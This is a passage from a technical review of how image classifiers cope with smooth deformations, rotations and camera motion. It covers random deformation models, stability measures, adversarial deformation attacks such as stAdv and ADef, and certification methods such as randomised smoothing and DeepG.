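The condition also rules out many harmless maps. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the factor is $2\sin(\theta/2)$ at every point. It exceeds ½ for angles above about 29 degrees and 1 for angles above 60 degrees, although every rotation is invertible.

### Ways to generate a deformation

Random deformations were first used in machine learning to enlarge training sets. *Unlocking Robust Semantic Segmentation Performance via Label-only Elastic Deformations* (2025) traces them to work on handwritten characters in 2003. It adds that researchers have seldom used them for labelling regions of ordinary photographs, because simple warping leaves artefacts.

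One common way to deform an image smoothly is to move a few control points and interpolate the displacement of every other pixel. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, placed a five-by-five grid of points on ImageNet photographs and moved each point at random by up to 10 pixels in each direction. They interpolated with a thin-plate spline, a formula modelled on the bending of a metal sheet. If the grid spans an image 224 pixels wide, neighbouring points start 56 pixels apart and can move at most 20 pixels closer together. Folds are therefore unlikely, but the method does not rule them out.

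Deformations produced by flows are always invertible. The tester chooses a smooth velocity field, lets every point of the picture move along it for one unit of time, and uses the final positions as the deformation. Points that start apart never meet, because only one path runs through each place at each moment, and running the flow backwards gives the inverse. *CoRLD* (2025), which compares shapes in medical and other images, uses velocity fields that stay constant in time. A flow can move points much further than the small-gradient condition allows. A computer divides the flow into many small steps, each with a gradient small enough to make it invertible, and a composition of invertible maps is invertible. However, a flow can never produce a mirror image, so *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) applies an affine map first.

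Other methods search for a displacement field that makes the model fail. The two best-known, stAdv and ADef, favour small or smooth fields but don't check for folds, so neither guarantees a diffeomorphism.

### Random waves at a chosen temperature

Petrini and colleagues wanted typical deformations of a controlled size. They measured size by the average of $|\nabla\tau|^2$ over the image, where $|\nabla\tau|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix $\nabla\tau$, and fixed the expected value of this average. Among all probability distributions over fields with that expected value, they chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread out. This way, they assumed nothing about the fields beyond their expected size and a border that stays in place.

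On a picture with coordinates $u$ and $v$ running from 0 to 1, the horizontal displacement is a sum of waves:

$$\tau_u = \sum_{i^2 + j^2 \le c^2} C_{ij}\,\sin(i\pi u)\,\sin(j\pi v), \qquad \text{variance of } C_{ij} = \frac{T}{i^2 + j^2}.$$

The vertical displacement is an independent sum of the same form. The whole numbers $i$ and $j$, both at least 1, count the half-waves across and down the picture, and the coefficients $C_{ij}$ are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Maximum entropy makes every wave contribute equally to the average squared gradient. Since a wave's contribution is proportional to $C_{ij}^2(i^2 + j^2)$, finer waves typically have smaller coefficients. The cut-off $c$ removes the finest waves. $T$, which Petrini and colleagues call the temperature by analogy with physics, sets the overall size of the displacements.

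To compare deformations with the pixel grid, they use $\delta$, the root-mean-square displacement in pixels. For a picture $n$ pixels wide and a large cut-off,

$$\delta^2 \approx \frac{\pi}{4}\, n^2\, T \ln c.$$

With $n = 32$ and $c = 3$ this gives $\delta^2 \approx 884\,T$, so an average displacement of one pixel needs a $T$ of about 0.0011. The formula is only approximate here, because it replaces a sum over waves with an integral, and a cut-off of 3 leaves just four waves: $(1,1)$, $(1,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,2)$. Adding them up directly gives

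$$\delta^2 = \frac{n^2 T}{2}\left(\frac12 + \frac15 + \frac15 + \frac18\right) \approx 525\,T,$$

and so $T \approx 0.0019$. At that temperature the centre of the picture typically moves by 1.4 pixels and the border not at all.

Both values are small enough to avoid folding. Petrini and colleagues estimate that $T$ must stay well below $8/(\pi^3 c^2)$, which is 0.029 for $c = 3$. Fitting to simulated fields gives a stricter limit of $4/(\pi^3 c^2 \ln c)$, or 0.013. Both limits fall quickly as $c$ grows. At $c = 15$, which they also used on small pictures, the fitted limit is about 0.0002, but a displacement of one pixel on a 32-pixel picture requires a $T$ of about 0.0006. Many of those fields may therefore fold somewhere, so the results for $c = 3$ are the cleaner test of diffeomorphisms.

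### Relative stability

How much a network's output $f$ changes under such a deformation is hard to interpret alone. A network that barely responds to any small change will look stable to deformations without having learned anything about them. Petrini and colleagues therefore divide by the response to random noise:

$$R_f = \frac{\left\langle \|f(I_\tau) - f(I)\|^2 \right\rangle}{\left\langle \|f(I + \eta) - f(I)\|^2 \right\rangle}.$$

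The angle brackets stand for the median, or in a variant the mean, over test pictures and random draws. The noise image $\eta$ has the same pixel distance from the original as a typical deformed picture. An $R_f$ of 1 means that a smooth deformation moves the network's output as far as noise of the same size. At 0.01, the deformation moves the output only a tenth as far, since the formula squares the distances.

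Before training, $R_f$ was close to 1 for every architecture and data set. Training lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks. This took at least about 1,000 training images, and $R_f$ kept falling as the training set grew. A fully connected network, whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours, became relatively less stable during training. For LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, $R_f$ fell below 1 only on CIFAR-10, where it reached 0.6.

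The most striking result was a correlation of 0.97 between $R_f$ and test error, both on logarithmic scales, across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10. The error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, so a network with an $R_f$ of 0.1 would have a test error of about 6 per cent, and one with an $R_f$ of 0.01 about 2 per cent.

Much of the ratio's correlation with test error comes from its denominator, the response to noise. Petrini and colleagues also measured the responses to deformation ($D_f$) and to noise ($G_f$) separately, each divided by the typical difference in output between two test pictures. The table gives the correlation of each with test error.

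| | Deformation alone, $D_f$ | Noise alone, $G_f$ | Ratio, $R_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

The negative numbers mean that more accurate networks react more strongly to noise. Petrini and colleagues suggest that a good classifier's output must change steeply near the boundary between two classes, which makes it sensitive to random changes in general. A network that is already insensitive to deformations needs fewer examples to learn where that steep change belongs. The correlation is clearly weaker outside CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, and on house numbers the response to deformation alone did better than the ratio.

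Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, explain how the sensitivity to noise arises. Most networks set negative values to zero after each layer, so the remaining noise is all positive. For bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, this raises the average from 0 to 0.4. The noise then accumulates instead of cancelling out when the network averages over neighbouring positions, which is known as pooling. Pooling therefore makes a network more sensitive to noise as well as more tolerant of small displacements.

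The 0.97 correlation is with errors on ordinary test photographs from the same collection as the training data. $R_f$ has not been shown to predict accuracy when a real object turns or the camera moves, because no such changes were tested. The 15 architectures included no vision transformers, but they ranged from fully connected networks to EfficientNets, and a range that wide tends to raise a correlation.

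### Why good features might be stable

The idea that image features should be stable to deformation had a mathematical basis before these measurements. Mallat developed the scattering transform, the fixed-filter classifier that did well in the Manitest comparison, to produce features that do not change when an image is shifted and change only a little when it is slightly deformed.

The Fourier transform gives simple features that do not change when a picture shifts but are unstable under small deformations. It splits the picture into waves, and the features are the strengths of those waves. Enlarging the picture by 1 per cent moves a texture with 100 cycles across the picture to about 99 cycles, which is a different entry in the list of wave strengths. Mallat shows that the change in the features grows in proportion to the frequency, so a tiny enlargement can have an arbitrarily large effect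 on fine detail.

The scattering transform replaces the endless waves with wavelets, which are short patches of wave. A wavelet that picks up fine detail responds to a broad band of frequencies, so 99 and 100 cycles fall in the same band. The method has three steps:

1. Filter the picture with wavelets of several sizes and orientations.
2. Take the absolute value of each result and average it over a region. Without the absolute value, the positive and negative parts would cancel.
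3. Averaging loses detail, so filter the absolute values with wavelets again and repeat.

For pictures confined to a fixed region, Mallat proves that features $\Phi$ of the desired kind, averaged over a wide enough window, satisfy a bound of the form

$$\|\Phi(I_\tau) - \Phi(I)\| \le C\left(\max|\nabla\tau| + \max|H\tau|\right),$$

where $H\tau$ collects the second derivatives of the displacement field and $C$ depends on the picture but not on the deformation. The size of $\tau$ itself does not appear, so a shift of the whole picture costs nothing and only bending and stretching count. A representation that gave every picture the same features would also satisfy the bound. Mallat rules out this trivial case by proving that the scattering transform keeps the norm of the picture.

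Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, extend the argument to a mathematical model much closer to ordinary convolutional networks. For $n$ layers, and gradients of at most ½, they prove

$$\|\Phi_n(I_\tau) - \Phi_n(I)\| \le \left(C_1(1+n)\max|\nabla\tau| + \frac{C_2}{\sigma_n}\max|\tau|\right)\|I\|.$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the width over which the last layer averages. A wider average makes the features less sensitive to shifts. The constant $C_1$ grows with the cube of the patch size, which is the width of each layer's input window relative to the resolution of the layer below. A network with larger patches needs fewer layers to reach the same $\sigma_n$, but this reduction is too small to offset the larger $C_1$. With this scaling, the deformation part of the bound is about seven times as large for patches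 of size 7 as for patches of size 3. This supports the common practice of stacking many layers with small filters.

For a trained network, the bound is multiplied by a factor for each layer, which measures how much that layer can amplify its input. If each of ten layers can double a signal, the bound grows by a factor of 1,024. The theorem still holds, but it then allows such large changes that we can learn little from it about a particular network.

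### Pooling and training

This theory and older engineering practice suggested that convolutional networks are accurate because pooling makes them stable to deformations. Ruderman and colleagues tested this idea by training otherwise similar networks with and without pooling layers. They measured how far a random deformation moved each layer's features, relative to the median distance between the features of different photographs.

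Before training, the networks with pooling were more stable than those without it, as expected. After training on ImageNet, the two kinds had almost the same pattern of sensitivity from layer to layer, and the networks with pooling had become more sensitive to deformation. CIFAR-10 networks with five different ways of reducing resolution also developed similar patterns of sensitivity during training. Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling provides more stability than the task needs, and that training has to undo some of it.

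Networks without pooling became stable by learning smooth filters, whose neighbouring weights are similar. Such a filter averages over nearby positions much as pooling does. To check that the task drives this, Ruderman and colleagues made artificial classes, each made up of deformed copies of one digit. The stronger the deformations within a class, the smoother the filters became. When trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, the different architectures no longer converged to similar patterns of stability.

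Tomasini and colleagues later showed that smooth filters are only one of the mechanisms. A network can also combine channels, the separate feature maps within a layer, for example by adding the outputs of two filters that are rotated copies of each other. Randomly rewiring the connections between channels destroys these combinations but leaves each filter intact. After rewiring, $R_f$ still fell with depth, but by less, so trained networks use both mechanisms.

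These experiments don't contradict the theorems, which bound how much features can change for given filters but don't predict how training will change the filters. The experiments do undermine the advice that more stability is always better. Ruderman and colleagues had no noise baseline, and their finding fits the weaker correlation that Petrini and colleagues later found between accuracy and stability to deformation alone.

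### Deformations chosen to fool a network

The deformations so far were random. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) instead searched for harmful ones, using a method they called stAdv. It gives each pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement, so deforming a 28-by-28-pixel digit involves 1,568 adjustable numbers, while rotating it involves one. An optimiser then minimises the sum of two terms. The first is small when the network gives a chosen wrong label. The second adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels' displacements, so minimising it keeps the deformation locally smooth.

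The attack succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of MNIST digits for three networks, and on 99.6 and 98.8 per cent of pictures for two CIFAR-10 networks. Xiao and colleagues report that people could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. The smoothness term penalises uneven displacements but sets no limit on them, so the success rates do not apply to a fixed test range and are hard to compare with worst-case accuracy under rotation. The penalty is also zero for a shift of the whole picture. Along a row of pixels, a two-pixel change in displacement gets the same penalty whether it happens over ten pixels or between two neighbours, where it can reverse their order. The optimised displacement fields may therefore contain folds.

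Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, measured size by the largest displacement of any pixel and counted an attack as successful only if this was at most 3 pixels. Let $g$ be the network's score for a rival label minus its score for the correct one, so that the attack succeeds once $g$ reaches zero. For a small field, the change in $g$ is approximately the sum over pixels of $d(x)\cdot\tau(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the network's gradient at a pixel multiplied by the local change in brightness. The smallest field, in the least-squares sense, that brings the approximation to zero is

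$$\tau(x) = -\frac{g}{\sum_y |d(y)|^2}\; d(x).$$

ADef smooths this field with a blur, deforms the picture, and repeats until the label changes, usually after four to seven rounds. Since $d$ is near zero wherever the brightness is uniform, most of the movement happens along edges. (ADef reads the brightness from $x + \tau(x)$ instead of $x - \tau(x)$, which only reverses the arrows.)

| | Accuracy (per cent) | Fooled by ADef (per cent of correct pictures) | Average largest displacement (pixels) |
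|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 99.0 | 99.9 | 1.20 |
| MNIST, network B | 98.9 | 99.5 | 1.08 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 77.6 | 98.9 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 77.0 | 99.8 | 0.56 |

On photographs, ADef could fool networks with a largest displacement of about half a pixel. Random deformations with an average displacement of a full pixel disturb trained networks much less than noise of the same size does, so the same kind of model can seem robust to typical deformations but vulnerable to worst-case ones. Some of ADef's success on photographs may come from the blur that interpolation adds, because a deformation that varies across the image gives the attack control over where the blur falls.

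A smooth deformation can also make the label doubtful, as rotation does when it turns a 6 into a 9. In one example from Alaifari and colleagues, changing the network's answer for a 9 to a 4 took a largest displacement of only 0.57 pixels, whereas a 1 took 2.53. A 9 with a slightly open loop looks like a 4, so keeping a deformation within the size limit does not guarantee that people would still agree with the original label.

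Training against pixel noise protected the two MNIST networks from ADef better than training on ADef's own deformations did. ADef fooled the noise-trained versions on only 6.7 and 20.4 per cent of digits, and the deformation-trained versions on 54.2 and 45.1 per cent. Pixel noise still fooled the deformation-trained versions every time. The benefit of noise training contrasts with the rotation experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, where it lowered worst-case accuracy on MNIST. However, ADef follows the network's gradients, so its failure to fool a network is weak evidence of robustness, as is the failure of a gradient-guided search for rotations.

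### Vision-language models and large encoders

*When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distorts pictures to look like wrinkled paper or cloth. The method adds ripples at three scales to give each point of the picture an imaginary height, moves each pixel in proportion to the local slope, and then brightens or darkens the picture according to height. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best settings so far, looks for wrinkles that change the model's label while keeping the picture similar to the original. The search needs only the model's outputs.

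The wrinkles are not strictly diffeomorphisms. Near the centre of a ripple, the height is shaped like a cone, whose slope points in opposite directions on either side of the tip. The displacement therefore jumps at the centre, although on a pixel grid the jump is spread over about a pixel. The brightness adjustment is not a contrast change either, because its factor varies across the image.

Hu and colleagues optimised the wrinkles against four versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match photographs with captions, using 300 photographs in 30 categories. They then showed the same altered photographs to models that write captions and answer questions, such as LLaVA-1.6. They report that the wrinkles substantially lowered performance on both tasks, and that three earlier attacks based on shadows and lighting lowered it less. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The attack combined warping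 with shading, so the results cannot be attributed to deformation alone. The wrinkles were also optimised for each photograph, so the results show near-worst cases rather than the effect of an average crumpled poster.

The kind of warp matters to these encoders too. *Constructive Distortion* (2025) stretches pictures to enlarge the parts relevant to a question, so that a model can read them better. Stretching whole rows and columns kept the overall distribution of CLIP features close to that of ordinary photographs, but free-form warps, which also bend straight lines, shifted it clearly. A model may therefore fail on a free-form warp partly because the picture looks unfamiliar, much as black borders inflated the measured sensitivity to shifts.

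Patch size may also matter. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that vision transformers with smaller patches better withstand spatial transformations chosen to fool them. Bietti and Mairal's bound suggests that smaller patches also help convolutional networks, but it does not cover transformers, whose layers combine information from the whole picture at once.

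## Proofs that cover a whole family of transformations

Engstrom and colleagues' grid search tested angles 2 degrees apart, so a network that misclassifies an image only at rotations between 10.5 and 11.5 degrees would pass. A finer grid narrows the gaps but cannot eliminate them, because angles vary continuously.

A certificate is a proof that a model gives an image the same label under every transformation in the test range. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the label is correct and the proof succeeds. A model's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under a search for transformations that cause errors.

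A tester can check every member of a finite family, such as whole-pixel shifts or rotations with nearest-neighbour interpolation, where rounding leaves only finitely many different pictures. Fischer and colleagues report that an earlier program took 714 seconds per ImageNet picture to check all rotations of up to 2 degrees this way. Rotation with bilinear interpolation produces a continuum of pictures, so it requires a proof, for which there are two main methods.

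### Smoothing over the parameters

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier $g$ from an existing network $f$. Suppose a family of transformations $\psi_\beta$, with parameter $\beta$, composes additively, so that applying $\psi_\gamma$ and then $\psi_\beta$ is the same as applying $\psi_{\beta+\gamma}$. To classify an image, $g$ draws many values of $\beta$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, transforms the image by each, runs $f$ on each result and returns the most frequent label.

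If someone has already transformed the image by $\gamma$, the total transformation is $\beta + \gamma$. The network $f$ then receives pictures from the same set as before, but their parameters follow a bell curve centred on $\gamma$. The proof only has to bound how much the label frequencies can change when the curve moves by $\gamma$.

Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the frequency of the top label before the move, and $p_B$ an upper limit on the frequency of any other label. The tester does not know which parameter values produce which label, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement. For a positive $\gamma$, the moved curve divided by the original one is $\exp\big((2\gamma z - \gamma^2)/2\sigma^2\big)$ at the value $z$, which increases with $z$. The top label therefore loses the most if it occupies the far left of the curve, and the rival gains the most if it occupies the far right. Let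 $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below $t$. After the move, the two frequencies are at worst

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right).$$

The top label stays ahead as long as the first is larger than the second, which gives the certified radius:

$$|\gamma| < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

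With several parameters, $|\gamma|$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Adding a constant to the brightness of every pixel is a simple case, because two such changes in a row equal one change by the sum of their constants. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.2$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$, the radius is $0.1 \times 2.56$, or about 0.26. Brightening or darkening the picture by less than the radius cannot change the label of $g$. At a change of 0.2, the top label still has a frequency of at least 61 per cent.

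This example ignores the limits of the brightness range. A pixel at 0.9 that goes up by 0.3 and then down by 0.3 should return to 0.9, but if values are clipped at 1, it ends at 0.7. The family then no longer composes, and the proof fails for overexposed pictures.

In practice the tester estimates $p_A$ from random draws. In *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing), Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) used 100,000 draws for families of this kind and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate is wrong. With these settings, the lower limit on $p_A$ is 0.99993 even if every draw gives the same label, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. The certificate applies to $g$, not $f$, so a user who wants the guarantee has to deploy the slower, smoothed classifier.

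The derivation requires transformations to compose but not to have inverses, so it also covers families that are not groups. Gaussian blurs are one example, because the squared widths of successive blurs add but no blur undoes another. When brightness and contrast change together, their parameters do not simply add. If the transformation maps a pixel of brightness $v$ to $e^k(v + b)$, then applying $(k_1, b_1)$ and then $(k_2, b_2)$ gives $e^{k_1+k_2}(v + b_1 + e^{-k_1}b_2)$, which rescales the second brightness change by $e^{-k_1}$. Li and colleagues adjust $p_A$ and $p_B$ for this rescaling before calculating the certified range.

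### Rotation and the interpolation error

Rotations compose exactly in the plane but not on pixels, because each rotation of a pixel image requires interpolation. Fischer and colleagues therefore smooth twice. They first smooth the network over pixel noise. Pixel noise is also an additive family, so the radius formula applies and guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within some pixel distance $E$. They then smooth that classifier over angles. If the interpolation error, the difference between rotating in two steps and in one, never exceeds $E$, the first smoothed classifier gives both versions the same label and the proof for exact rotations still holds.

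Everything then depends on the bound for the error. Fischer and colleagues offer three:

- a bound that holds for most images from a given source, estimated from the training data;
- a tighter bound for each test image, which supports a claim about accuracy on similar images;
- a bound for a picture that may already have been rotated, found by calculating limits on every original it could have come from.

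Someone who receives a tilted photograph may want to know whether the original would have had the same label. Proving that the label holds for all rotations of the tilted picture is not enough, because rotating it back does not restore the original. Fischer and colleagues tested MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, and could certify for 81 per cent of them that the original had the same label. Each certificate took about 25 seconds.

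With 200 angles and 2,500 noise images per angle, nested smoothing runs the network half a million times for one ImageNet picture, which takes about 400 seconds.

Li and colleagues avoid composing rotations at all. Their method turns a grid search into a proof:

1. Rotate the picture by evenly spaced angles across the range.
2. Smooth the network over pixel noise and calculate, for each rotated picture, the pixel distance $R$ within which its label cannot change.
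3. Calculate an upper limit $M$ on the pixel distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the nearest rotated picture from step 1.
4. If all the labels agree and $M$ is smaller than the smallest $R$, the label holds at every angle.

Step 3 rotates the picture by many more angles between each neighbouring pair of angles from step 1, and adds an allowance for what could happen between those extra angles. The allowance comes from a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a quantity can change. Here the constant is calculated from how far each pixel lies from the centre and how much the brightness varies around that pixel. The network doesn't have to run on the extra rotations. In one CIFAR-10 setting, with 556 angles in step 1 and 200 in each gap, the smoothed network had to classify 556 pictures instead of about 111,000.

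Sudden jumps at the border would make the allowance too large, so Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This removes about 21 per cent of a square image, so their certificates don't cover the corners.

### Certified and measured accuracy

Li and colleagues compared their smoothed networks with ordinary ones on 500 test images from each dataset. The MNIST network had seven layers and the CIFAR-10 network more than a hundred. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Attacked" is the lowest accuracy across three searches for harmful transformation parameters.

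| | Ordinary, untouched | Ordinary, attacked | Smoothed, attacked | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | 98.6 | 11.0 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 88.6 | 21.4 | 69.2 | 63.6 |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 74.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet, enlargement or shrinking up to 30% | 74.4 | 49.8 | 36.4 | 26.4 |
| ImageNet, brightness up to ±40% | 74.4 | 18.4 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

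On MNIST and CIFAR-10, even the certified figures are far above what the ordinary network achieved under attack. On ImageNet, this holds for brightness but not for rotation or scale. The smoothed network for rotation classified only 46.2 per cent of untransformed images correctly, and under attack it did no better than the ordinary network. Its advantage is that it comes with a proof, whereas the ordinary network's 37.0 per cent under attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, and a more thorough search might lower it.

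The pixel noise causes much of the loss in accuracy. Halving the noise raised the rotation network's accuracy on unmodified ImageNet images to 55.6 per cent but lowered its certified accuracy to 9.8 per cent. Doubling the original amount lowered both, to 32.2 and 20.0 per cent respectively.

Fischer and colleagues also found that smoothing an ordinary ImageNet network over angles alone, without pixel noise, gave 76 per cent accuracy against the worst of 100 random rotations, compared with 56 per cent for the unsmoothed network. No proof applies to that version because the rotations do not compose. The provable version reached 16 per cent at 30 degrees, and only against randomly chosen rotations, because calculating the worst interpolation error for such large pictures was too slow. Its underlying network, trained to withstand noise, classified 38 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly.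 A practitioner who cares more about measured robustness than proof might reasonably prefer the unproven version.

### Bounding the output over a box of parameters

The second method leaves the network as it is and calculates limits on its output for a whole range of parameters at once. The best-known program of this kind is DeepG, from 2019. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain its steps for rotation:

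1. For each pixel, calculate the brightness at a sample of angles, and fit one straight line below these values and one above them, as tightly as possible.
2. Calculate a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the true brightness and each line.
3. Move each line outwards until it is valid at every angle, not only the sampled ones.
4. Pass the lines through the network layer by layer to obtain limits on each label's score. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, the proof is complete.

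In step 3, suppose the lower line is 0.01 below the true brightness in the middle of a 2-degree interval, and the gap can change by at most 0.05 per degree. At the ends of the interval, one degree away, the line could then be 0.04 too high, so the program lowers it by 0.04. If the interval is half as wide and the gap in its middle is again 0.01, the program lowers the line by only 0.015. Splitting a range into small intervals therefore makes the limits tighter but requires more calculations.

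The lines matter because they capture how pixels change together. Suppose two pixels brighten identically from 0 to 1 as the picture turns, and a unit of the network subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a program using only the range of each pixel would have to allow any result from −1 to 1. In Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, plain intervals certified 20.2 per cent of pictures and DeepG certified 62.5 per cent.

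DeepG is slow, and most later work tries to speed it up. Cohen and colleagues replaced its repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels in parallel, and call the result Super-DeepG. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, wrote a faster but less precise verifier, FGV, and used it during training to produce networks that are easy to certify. Cohen and colleagues ran all three programs:

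| Test (rotation) | Program | Untouched accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° | DeepG | 98.0 | 98.0 | 211 |
| MNIST, up to 30° | Super-DeepG | 98.0 | 98.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | DeepG | 74.0 | 65.0 | 2,390 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | Super-DeepG | 74.0 | 65.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10°, network trained with FGV | FGV | 80.5 | 63.2 | 1.0 |
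| TinyImageNet, up to 5°, network trained with FGV | FGV | 26.0 | 13.1 | 0.8 |

The speeds differ partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. FGV did poorly on networks that had not been trained for it. On the CIFAR-10 network in the third row, it certified at most 23 per cent, however finely it split the range. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead replaces each straight line with several joined segments. This was more precise than Super-DeepG on 6-degree intervals, certifying 91 per cent of MNIST digits compared with 86 per cent. But Super-DeepG reached 98 per cent with 1-degree intervals and was still faster.

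All of these networks are small by current standards, and even TinyImageNet pictures are only 64 pixels wide. For larger ranges of transformations, these methods certify far fewer pictures than smoothing does. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 30 degrees, Li and colleagues certified 63.6 per cent of pictures by smoothing, while DeepG certified 10.6 per cent with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) handles large ImageNet networks under rotation, shift and scaling combined. It bounds how the network's output varies with the few parameters of the transformation, instead of passing bounds through each layer.

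Cohen and colleagues, of Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, reject smoothing for their purposes because they need guarantees that hold with certainty. However, the chance of a false certificate can be made very small. If all 100,000 random samples agree, cutting that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius that can be certified only from $3.8\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$. A stronger reason to avoid smoothing is that the smoothed network is slower and often less accurate than the original.

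### Smooth deformations

*DeformRS* (2021) extends smoothing from single transformations such as rotation to deformations given by a displacement field. Displacement fields do not compose additively. If a picture has moved by $\tau_1$ and then moves by $\tau_2$, the brightness at $x$ comes from

$$x - \tau_2(x) - \tau_1\big(x - \tau_2(x)\big),$$

so the first field acts at a slightly different place from the second. The mismatch is at most the largest gradient of $\tau_1$ times the length of $\tau_2$. With a gradient of 0.1 and a movement of 3 pixels, it is at most 0.3 pixels. A tester can avoid it by adding the random noise to the displacement field itself and interpolating once, from the original picture. The resulting proof covers deformations of a known original, and does not automatically cover a picture that arrives already deformed.

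Proofs are also harder when a transformation has many parameters. A free displacement field on a 32-by-32 picture has 2,048 numbers, and the certified radius limits the square root of the sum of their squares. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel changes 1,024 of these numbers by 1, so the radius must be at least 32 to cover it. With $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$ the radius is $2.33\sigma$, so $\sigma$ would have to be about 14 pixels, and independent random displacements of that size at every point would scramble the picture. Proofs over a few smooth waves, or over the six parameters of an affine map, are much more practical.

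*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to other complex image transformations and performs about as well as Li and colleagues' method on simple ones such as blur and shifts.

### Moving the camera through a known scene

A camera that moves forward shifts near objects across the picture more than distant ones, so no single affine map or homography describes the change unless the scene is flat. With a three-dimensional model of the scene, a computer can draw the picture from any camera position, and the position becomes the parameter. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2022) uses a dense cloud of coloured points recorded throughout a room and smooths the classifier over camera movements. It certifies 81.7 per cent accuracy for movements of up to 10 centimetres towards or away from the object, and also tests the method on a real robot arm holding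 a camera. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hanjiang Hu and colleagues, 2023) smooths over pixel noise instead. Its proof divides the range of camera positions into small parts and bounds how much the picture changes within each. It reaches about 80 per cent certified accuracy with only 30 per cent of the drawn pictures.

Deterministic proofs cover much smaller camera movements than smoothing does. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) renders the scene from closely spaced positions, then bounds each pixel with straight lines, as DeepG does. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a yearly contest for verification programs that now includes the same room. The contest uses networks of four and six layers, pictures of 32 by 56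 pixels, and movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The smallest shift is a ten-thousandth of the 10 centimetres that smoothing covers, and the smallest rotation would move the picture by less than a thousandth of a pixel with any ordinary lens.

Flat scenes need no cloud of points, because a change in the camera's position then acts on the picture as a homography. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive this homography from the camera's position and angles and bound each pixel as in DeepG. They certified the following percentages of cases, on 100 pictures from each collection:

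| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting the picture), 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning sideways), 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Pitch (turning up or down), 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |

On MNIST, the certified share for yaw fell from 76 per cent at 1 degree to zero at 10 degrees. How the border was filled affected these proofs, as it does ordinary tests. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the certified share was 34 per cent when the empty area was filled with black and 42 per cent when it was filled with mirrored content.

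Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16 per cent of its test pictures for movements of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. They read these results as evidence that the networks are vulnerable. That may be true, but a proof can also fail when the network classifies every moved or rotated picture correctly. The straight-line limits admit pictures that no camera could produce, and 178 of the proofs for traffic signs ran out of time. Measuring accuracy under a search over the same movements would show how many of the failures come from the networks and how many from the proofs.

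### Robustness only to the modelled family

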